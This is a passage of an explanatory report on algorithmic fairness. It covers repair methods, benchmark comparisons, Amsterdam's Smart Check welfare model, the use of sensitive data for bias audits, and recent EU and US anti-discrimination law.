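Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that both sides of the COMPAS dispute considered only the decision itself. A perfect risk score would have equal error rates and equal PPVs, but courts that detained everyone it flagged would still jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Green attributes the racial difference in reoffending partly to past and present discrimination, so detaining people based on the score would punish them for the effects of that discrimination.

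Green proposes two kinds of reform. One is to reduce the difference in base rates, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, which research has linked to lower crime. The other is to make a high score less harmful. Courts could offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention, or detain fewer people overall. Green reports that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending.

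In the loan example, a public guarantee could cover $300 of the $700 that the lender loses on each default in South. The lender would then break even there at a repayment rate of 400/(300 + 400) = 57%, instead of 70%. It would approve everyone, using the same scores as before, and the 60-point gap in approval rates would disappear. The groups would still repay at different rates, but nobody would be refused a loan because of it. The guarantee would cost $60,000, since 200 of South's 500 borrowers would default.

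The theorems still hold under these reforms. The measures conflict until base rates are equal, and courts and lenders have to decide cases in the meantime. But the harm a gap causes depends on what happens to the people it disadvantages, which is a policy choice.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". This is a weaker claim than saying that every model wrongs someone, which would follow only if fairness required satisfying every measure. The theorems also don't fix the size of the gaps. The COMPAS and lending examples show that some gaps can shrink a great deal, though the trade-off depends on the data and the measure the decision-maker chooses.

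## How far have repairs worked, and what did they cost?

A developer who has chosen a measure of fairness can try to close the gap between groups by changing the training data (pre-processing), how the model learns (in-processing), or how scores turn into decisions (post-processing). Any loss of accuracy varies a great deal with the data, and it is hard to measure when the records themselves are unfair.

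### Changing the data

The simplest data repair is reweighting, which makes some records count for more than others during training. A common scheme gives each record the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

In the loan example, a borrower from group B who repaid gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.32 = 1.09, and one who defaulted gets 0.83. In group A, the weights are 0.92 for repaying and 1.25 for defaulting. In the weighted data, both groups repay at a rate of 70%.

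A blind model trained on these weighted records gives North a score of 76.6% and South a score of 63.4%, instead of 80% and 60%. The threshold is still 70%, so the lender makes the same decisions as before. Reweighting changes outcomes only if it moves people's scores across the threshold, so a developer has to check the decisions, not just the balance of the data.

Other methods edit the records. Some require the developer to sort features into those that may legitimately carry the influence of race into a decision, such as wealth, and those that may not. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, point out that some features fit neither list. A postcode can reflect segregation, but in a town that depends on one factory it can also indicate that residents may soon lose their income. Blocking the postcode discards that information. Zheng and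 colleagues propose estimating the hidden economic factor separately, so that it is independent of race, and keeping only that estimate.

### Constraining the training

A developer can instead make training minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the gap. The adversarial methods used for erasure work in a similar way.

In the loan example, the blind model's only input is the applicant's district, so it can vary only the share of applicants it approves in North (n) and in South (s). Because 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in North, the two groups' approval rates differ by 0.6 × (n − s). The penalty can close this gap only by making the model approve the same share in both districts, which leaves the lender with no expected profit.

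### Setting thresholds by group

The lender could also keep its scores and apply a different rule to each group. To raise group B's true positive rate from 25% to group A's 84.2%, it would have to approve 269 of the 320 people in group B who would repay, instead of 80. The additional 189 live in South, where only 60% repay, so the lender would have to approve about 316 (79%) of group B's 400 applicants there. All 400 have the same score, so it would have to choose among them at random.

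| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 of 500 (20%) | 416 of 500 (83%) |
| True positive rate | 25% | 84.2% |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 81.3% |
| Repay, among those approved | 80% | 65% |
| Lender's expected profit from both groups | $50,000 | $18,400 |

The repair costs the lender $31,600, which is less than the $50,000 it would lose by treating the districts alike. But the rule has to use group membership. Under it, the lender refuses everyone in group A who lives in South and approves most people in group B with the same score. The rule also fails equalized odds, because group B's false positive rate is now 15 points higher than group A's. About 126 of the new borrowers would default, which could leave them worse off than if the lender had refused them.

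### Which repairs do best in large comparisons?

Group thresholds are so simple that researchers widely assumed more elaborate methods could beat them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with about 11,000 models. Most of their data came from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, and the models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. They combined five repair methods with four ordinary learning methods and compared how well the repairs traded accuracy against equalized odds.

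Earlier comparisons were often misleading, because one repair could look better than another only because it started from a more accurate model or closed less of the gap. To see how good each model's underlying scores were, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model by dropping the fairness requirement and choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy. They then took the model with the best scores and set a separate threshold for each group, allowing gaps of various sizes. At every size of gap, this model matched or beat all the others.

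The elaborate methods sometimes helped by producing more accurate scores. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores came from a repair method, and group thresholds could then make the remaining fairness correction. One of the training methods took about ten times as long to run as ordinary training.

Theory helps explain the result. If scores are close to the true probabilities, setting a separate threshold for each group is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates, and modern methods probably produce such scores on large tables of data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. The error rates of the most accurate income model differed by up to 38 points across four racial groups, but by at most 16 points between white and Black people. A repair tested on only two groups may therefore leave larger gaps between other groups.

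For images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared about a dozen methods on seven data sets, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. Many earlier papers had compared their methods with poorly tuned models, which made the repairs look better than they were.

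*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that established repairs consistently did better than methods that give a language model carefully chosen examples and ask it to classify rows of a table.

Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported in 2021 that adjusting the selection for each group greatly reduced disparities, with negligible loss of accuracy, in models for real programmes that allocate scarce help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. One likely reason is that most of the decisions that change are near the cut-off, where people have similar scores. Dropping an attribute often reduces performance only slightly for the same reason. The lender in the loan example loses much more because it has only two scores, 20 points apart. A simulated lender with richer survey data, described earlier, could equalise true positive rates between education groups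 at a cost of only 3%.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Sometimes a developer can shrink a gap just by choosing a different model, without any special method. Suppose the lender could use phone bill records instead of districts. Half of each group pays its phone bills on time. Across both groups, 80% of those who pay on time would repay a loan, compared with 60% of the others.

| | Model using district | Model using phone bills |
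|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 500 | 500 |
| Loans repaid | 400 | 400 |
| Expected profit | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Group A approved | 80% | 50% |
| Group B approved | 20% | 50% |

The two models are equally accurate and profitable, but the phone-bill model has no gap, compared with 60 points for the other. However, it is no longer calibrated by group. Group A still repays more often overall, so a score of 80% might mean an 86% chance of repayment in group A and 74% in group B.

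This example is extreme, since a lender that had both kinds of record would probably use both. But in practice, many different models often have about the same accuracy, which is called model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history. Other models have the same overall accuracy but make different predictions for particular people, so their gaps between groups can differ.

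Multiplicity matters in US law because of the less discriminatory alternative. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that a company accused of disparate impact can defend its model as serving a business necessity, but may still be liable if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory model would serve the same purpose. Courts have sometimes expected the company to make a reasonable search for such a model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports the argument that companies generally should have this duty. That seems sensible, because a rejected applicant can't train rival models on a lender's data. The duty exists only where disparate impact law applies, so the federal credit rule of April 2026 weakens it for many loans.

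Whether to require a search for fairer models depends on how much the search achieves. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) argues for measuring this by comparing the fairest of the accurate models with one chosen without considering fairness. In Tan, Hu and Zhang's tests, the choices of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) and pretrained starting point affected both accuracy and gaps between groups. The number of layers mattered less, so a developer with limited time could start with the other two settings.

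A search can also find a model that only seems fairer. Developers usually choose between models using validation data, which are records held back for that purpose. DFR, one of the methods Tan, Hu and Zhang tested, improved accuracy for both groups in all seven data sets when measured on validation data, but in only two when measured on fresh test data.

### Levelling down

If the lender only has to equalise true positive rates, it can refuse 281 of the 400 group A applicants it used to approve, which lowers group A's rate to 25%. This costs $28,100, about $3,500 less than raising group B's rate by approving more of its applicants. Critics call this levelling down, because nobody in group B gains a loan and 225 people in group A who would have repaid lose theirs.

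The same thing happens in image recognition. One of the methods in Tan, Hu and Zhang's comparison, MCDP, penalises differences in how often a model gives each group a positive prediction. In a test of recognising wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, it raised the score for demographic parity between men and women from 67 to 93 out of 100. But accuracy fell for both sexes. It dropped from 86.6% to 80.3% overall, and from 83.8% to 77.1% for the sex with the lower accuracy.

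Tan, Hu and Zhang therefore adopt a standard from earlier research called fairness without harm, which a repaired model meets only if no group's error rate is higher than under the ordinary model. The most reliable method by this standard was data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and was not designed as a fairness repair. It did at least as well as the ordinary model for both groups on all seven data sets, but the difference in accuracy between the groups grew slightly on five of them.

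*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight repairs on 44 tasks, using well-known tabular data on income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care. The disadvantaged group usually gained and the advantaged group usually lost, whereas the earlier studies of images and text that the paper summarises had found levelling down. The next table gives averages over 32 of the tasks for three of the repairs.

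| Repair | Favourable decisions, advantaged group | Favourable decisions, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise odds | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

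Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and worry that it will make people resist such repairs. As an alternative, they applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group then kept its favourable decisions, and the overall share of favourable decisions was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender might be able to afford the extra loans, but a college with a fixed number of places cannot admit more people from one group without admitting fewer from another.

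Whether a loss for the advantaged group counts against a repair depends on why that group was ahead. If a hiring model gave men jobs they did not deserve, removing that advantage is part of the correction. A less accurate medical diagnosis for one group is much harder to defend when nobody else benefits.

### When the records misstate the cost

All these costs are calculated from the recorded outcomes. If strict record-keeping is the only reason for the South branch's lower repayment rate, 80% of its applicants would actually repay. Each of the 316 extra loans to group B would then earn $100 on average instead of losing $100. Group thresholds would therefore earn the lender $31,600, although they cost $31,600 according to its records.

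Sariola, Button and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Fairness* that biased labels can also make a failed repair look successful. They used a field experiment in which economists had sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 American job openings. The younger and older applicants were equally qualified, so any difference in how employers treated them was due to age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

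The researchers trained models to imitate the employers. In one version they used a common repair, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. In another they corrected the labels by estimating how much being young had raised each applicant's chances, then reversing the decisions that age seemed to have affected most until the callback rates were equal. The table gives the difference in false positive rates for one type of model. A positive number means the model favoured younger applicants.

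| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Employers' decisions | 3.8 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Employers' decisions | −3.1 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Corrected | 4.2 |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | 1.7 |

The common repair seemed to overcorrect slightly in favour of older applicants when the model was tested against the employers' own decisions, but the same model still favoured younger applicants when tested against the corrected labels. A neural network repaired in the same way had a gap of 9.5 points on the corrected labels. Training on corrected labels reduced the gap by 60% and lowered AUC by about one point.

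The experiment is good evidence that developers can't judge a repair by labels that contain the original prejudice, but weaker evidence for this particular correction. Sariola and colleagues used the same procedure to correct the training and test labels, which gave their method an advantage, and nobody knows which individual applicants the employers discriminated against. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs below 0.6. Few developers could copy the method, because their applicants differ in qualifications as well as age, so they can't assume that equal callback rates would be fair.

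### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried more of these repairs in public than almost any other government. Its experiment is known in detail because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data. The main accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The first is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, and the second is a technical analysis.

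When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and treat groups more equally. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because a national system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

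Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. These records had serious weaknesses. The city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

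The city consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not approve it. Its members persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. They argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

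In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the measure, as in the COMPAS dispute.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
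| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to investigate women and Dutch people without good reason.

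The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among cases that did not. On the test applications, this almost eliminated the gap between nationalities. But the model was still biased against men, and Lighthouse Reports found that the repair had made it more unfair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table also grew.

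In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the journalists, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

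Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life does. That would explain the extra investigations, but not the change in which groups were wrongly flagged more often. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if the model treated both sexes alike. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people.

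The city's summary on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, which mattered most in the decision to end the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023, and the city council supported his decision the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

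Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more work would not have helped. He argued that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that the city could not check every combination.

Stopping the model did not end the bias, because the city went back to the caseworkers it had found to be biased. The city promised a report on their decisions but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the old process had many of the faults people criticised in the model. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the city's pre-pilot claim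 that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What happens after deployment

Smart Check's reweighting balanced one set of past applications but left the subjective labels and unrepresentative training cases unchanged. The health-risk tool's new label corrected the cause of the disparity and greatly reduced the gap in national records. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a repair that corrects a known fault is more likely to work on new people than one that offsets the fault's effects in a particular data set.

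Gaps can also change without any repair. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search program to draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so the conclusion of a single-year audit would have depended on the year.

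Men and women did about equally well over the whole period, but there were large differences within some groups. For jobs with middling salaries, women were 79% as likely as men to be shortlisted. For women aged 46 to 55, the figure was 77%. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Adjusting the program's scores could not have helped them, because they never entered the process. The agency would also have struggled to find the causes, because the vendor kept its matching method secret, staff did not record why they chose candidates, and 24% of the records lacked gender.

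Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, and the Amsterdam pilot supports this, since the city discovered the new bias only because it kept checking after the repair had seemed to work. Rotterdam also gave up on a welfare model. It stopped developing an improved version because it could not rule out that features such as language skills were revealing people's origins, according to the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients*.

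Many Dutch agencies still use automated tools to choose which cases to examine. In June 2026 the government told parliament that some of them test these tools for bias, but that such testing is not yet routine. The letter, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), promises standard testing methods. It adds that agencies are still unsure when the law allows them to use sensitive personal data for these tests.

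## Is sensitive data needed to correct bias, and is its use lawful?

An organisation that does not record people's race or sex cannot directly measure whether its decisions favour one race or sex. The lender in the loan example would know that it had approved 500 of 1,000 applicants, but not that 400 of them belonged to group A. The law professor Pauline Kim points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect. But collecting the data has risks. Thieves could steal it, staff could use it to discriminate, and applicants who fear such misuse may withhold it.

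### Three uses of group data

In an audit, an organisation compares decisions or errors between groups after the model has made its predictions. The model never receives the group data, which the organisation can keep in a separate file. The organisation often needs this data for only a sample of people. A large lender with the approval rates in the loan example could usually estimate the 60-point gap to within 8 points by learning which group each of 400 random applicants belongs to, with about 200 in each group.

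A developer can use people's group membership to train a model without using it to apply the model. Reweighting and Pope and Sydnor's method both work this way, so the developer needs to know group membership only for the people in past records.

Using the group in individual decisions requires the most data, because the organisation must know every new applicant's group. This applies to separate thresholds for each group and to any model that takes the group as an input.

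A bias found using group data can sometimes be corrected without it. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' race to discover that the health-risk tool understated Black patients' needs, but the corrected tool predicted a different label and, like the original, did not use race as an input.

### Guessing people's groups

Auditors who lack group data often infer it. A popular American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

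P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a white person is four times as likely as a Black person to live in a certain area. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, so someone with that surname in that area has a 27% chance of being Black. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally Financial, according to *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025).

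BISG works badly for some people, such as those who changed their surname after marrying someone of another race. The same paper describes work by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues, who trained several models to infer a sensitive attribute. All were right 82% to 85% of the time, but they made different kinds of mistakes, which affected how well they could be used to measure fairness.

The loan example shows how much the kind of mistake matters. The table compares two ways of guessing applicants' groups that are equally accurate.

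| How the lender assigns groups | Accuracy | Approval gap it finds |
|---|---|---|
| True group | 100% | 60 points |
| Guesses whose errors are unrelated to approval | 80% | 36 points |
| Everyone in North counted as A, everyone in South as B | 80% | 100 points |

In the second row, 20% of the people in each guessed group belong to the other group, which shrinks the measured gap to (1 − 2 × 0.2) × 60 = 36 points. In the third row, the lender guesses each person's group from the same feature it uses to decide on loans. Everyone it counts as A gets a loan and everyone it counts as B is refused, so the measured gap is larger than the real one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger.

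An auditor can avoid the second error by using probabilities instead of firm guesses. Each applicant in North counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 of a person in group B, and the reverse applies in South. This gives the correct gap of 60 points, because the lender treats everyone within a district alike. If a prejudiced lender instead approved only the 400 group A applicants in North and refused the 100 from group B, the true gap would be 80 points, but the weighted estimate would be only 48. The method therefore understates the gap when a lender discriminates directly.

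Guessed sensitive attributes may be more useful for repairing a model than for measuring its bias. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* tested six repairs on three data sets, using inferred race or gender. When the inferences were reasonably accurate, the repaired models were fairer than the best ordinary model and about as accurate. The repair least affected by wrong inferences adjusts features until their distributions match across groups. The tests used only two values each for race and gender, so they may understate the difficulty with more groups.

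### Asking people and protecting their answers

Asking people for their sensitive data in a survey avoids having to guess it, but they may not answer. Wang and colleagues note that some applicants withhold their sex when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination.

Missing answers can distort an audit as badly as wrong ones. Suppose the lender surveys applicants after its decisions, and 80% of those it approved reply, but only 20% of those it refused do. In group A, 320 approved and 20 refused applicants reply, so the approval rate appears to be 94%. In group B, 80 approved and 80 refused applicants reply, so the rate appears to be 50%. The audit would find a gap of 44 points, when the true gap is 60. The lender could avoid this problem by asking before it decides, although applicants might then worry more about how it will use their answers.

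A trusted third party can reassure them by holding the answers and giving the lender only totals. With multiparty computation, no single organisation needs to see anyone's answer. Each applicant codes their group as 0 for A or 1 for B and splits that number into two random-looking parts. Someone in group B might send 734 to one server and −733 to another. Neither part alone reveals the group, but each server can add up the parts it holds for approved applicants. Adding the two servers' totals gives the number of approved applicants from group B.

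This protects people only if the servers' operators don't share the individual parts, and if the totals cover enough people. It is also hard to organise. In 2018 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed using multiparty computation to build fair models, but according to the 2025 paper, their method needs all users to be online at once.

### Doing without group data

Other methods need no group labels. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to perform as well as possible for whichever part of the population it serves worst, instead of minimising average error. A related method gives more weight to people whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

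These methods assume that the people a model gets wrong are the disadvantaged ones. Wang and colleagues object that the worst-served "group" may be little more than a collection of misclassified cases. In the loan example, the model is wrong about 400 people, but 140 of them belong to group A, and 100 are people in North who got loans they would not repay. A search for large errors would also have missed the bias of the health-risk tool, which predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An organisation without group data can't check whether these methods have narrowed the gap it cares about.

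### European Union law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs a specific exception to compare ethnic groups. Explicit consent is one exception, though a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

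Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. It lets them process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not share it with anyone else, and must record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

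These conditions suit audits and retraining but fit group thresholds badly, because a system that sets thresholds by ethnicity must keep collecting it from every new applicant. Equality law can also restrict individual decisions based on attributes outside the special categories, such as sex. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics.

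The exception adopted in 2024 does not cover companies that only use a high-risk system, or developers of systems that are not high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would extend the exception to both groups and replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The European Parliament and national governments had to approve the package and could change its wording, so an organisation that wants to rely on the wider exception should check the text in force.

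### Is a race-aware correction itself discrimination?

In the United States, a model that does not use race may still have a disparate impact if its results differ widely between racial groups. Using race to correct the gap can reduce that legal risk, but the correction may itself be disparate treatment.

The second risk is greatest when race affects an individual decision. In its April 2026 rule on credit, the CFPB wrote that directly considering a protected attribute when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. Congress made an exception for age, which lenders may use in a statistically sound scoring system. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for each group did very well in Cruz and Hardt's tests, but most American lenders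 and employers would struggle to defend them in court.

Using sensitive data to audit for bias is legally much safer than using it to correct bias. Kim notes that organisations collect demographic information so routinely that hardly anyone challenges it. However, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex. The exceptions are mortgages, where federal law requires them to ask, and certain tests of their own compliance. Auditors of car loans and credit cards therefore rely on inferring applicants' race and sex.

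The main dispute is about training. Some scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, defend race-aware algorithms under the Supreme Court's rules on affirmative action. Kim thinks this concedes too much, because those rules treat a practice as unlawful unless it meets a very demanding standard. Kim argues that courts should first ask whether a particular correction discriminates against anyone.

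Kim argues that many ways of correcting bias are not unlawful discrimination. Equally accurate models can treat the same person differently, so no single model is the correct one, and people who would have done better under another model can't necessarily claim that they were entitled to its result. Developers can also fill gaps in the data or redefine the problem, as the makers of the health-risk tool did, without preferring one group's members over another's. Kim accepts that some other corrections are probably unlawful, and that the law is unclear about many that use race when making predictions.

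The opposing view is that a neutral rule can still discriminate if someone chose it for its effect on a racial group. Suppose the lender replaces the district model with the equally profitable phone-bill model to close the gap. Approvals in group A fall from 400 to 250. The new rule applies to everyone in the same way, but a rejected applicant from group A could argue that the lender adopted it because of race.

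*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives that argument some support. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But those firefighters had already taken the exam. A lender that compares models before anyone applies has not taken a result away from a particular person, so Kim's argument is stronger there.

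The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opposes race-aware corrections more broadly. In a notice about organisations it funds, HUD (2026) argues that these organisations can discover unintended disparities only by investigating outcomes by race, and that the threat of liability then pushes them to change those outcomes by treating racial groups differently. HUD considers such treatment unconstitutional in most cases. This is a serious objection to group thresholds, but it is less convincing against replacing a faulty label, since the developer can justify the new label by its accuracy and apply it to everyone.

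### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court ruling, but agencies can rewrite their regulations and stop bringing cases. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before its new rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

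| Area | Federal change | Can private plaintiffs still claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | New CFPB rule took effect on 21 July 2026 | Disputed, and the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Housing, including mortgages | HUD proposed removing its regulations in January 2026 and had not finished by August | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Employment | Covered by the executive order | Yes, under a 1971 Supreme Court ruling and later legislation |
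| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department removed its rules in December 2025, and HUD proposed doing so in August 2026 | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

The last row matters for schools and public services. Private plaintiffs there could already sue only over intentional discrimination, so enforcing disparate-impact rules fell to federal agencies. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

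For credit, the CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the statute. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to the effect of an action, and the CFPB found no similar phrase in the credit law. Opponents answered that a 1976 Senate report told courts and agencies they could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and that some appeals courts had accepted claims based on those effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. In May, fair housing groups asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). The October lawsuit Rouzer describes is in Massachusetts.

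The rule also restricts one of the few ways a lender could openly use a protected attribute in individual decisions. Special purpose credit programmes serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and lenders could previously limit them to applicants who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to challenge the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the changes practically end such programmes at for-profit lenders.

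Together, these changes give a credit-card lender less reason under federal law to measure the racial gap in the decisions of a model that doesn't use race, and more reason to avoid using race to correct that gap. Lenders still have some reason to measure it. Some commenters on the proposal, including lenders' representatives, asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still infer applicants' demographics to test their own decisions, partly because other federal and state laws still recognise disparate impact.

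### State and local law

In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and health care. They affirmed that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and said they would continue to enforce them, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also accused the company of failing to test its models for disparate impact. A lender that never estimates its applicants' race would find such testing difficult.

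Rules for employers also vary by place. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit of them every year. The audit must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an employer can't comply just by removing those attributes from the tool.

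## Is bias inherent in learning from patterns?

The audits that New York requires and the repairs that developers attempt both assume that a less biased system is possible. Some philosophers, lawyers and media theorists think the problem is prediction or pattern recognition itself. They make at least four claims, which are easy to confuse, though someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest. The claims are that nobody can learn from examples without bias, that predictions repeat an unequal past, that recognising a pattern already sorts people into categories, and that it is wrong to judge one person by data about others.

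### No learner can do without assumptions

Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program with no inductive bias could only look up cases it had already seen. Suppose, for example, that a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each borrower. That makes eight possible kinds of borrower, and the lender has records of six.

| Pays rent on time | Same bank for five years | Same job for a year | Record |
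|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Repaid |
| Yes | Yes | No | Repaid |
| Yes | No | Yes | Repaid |
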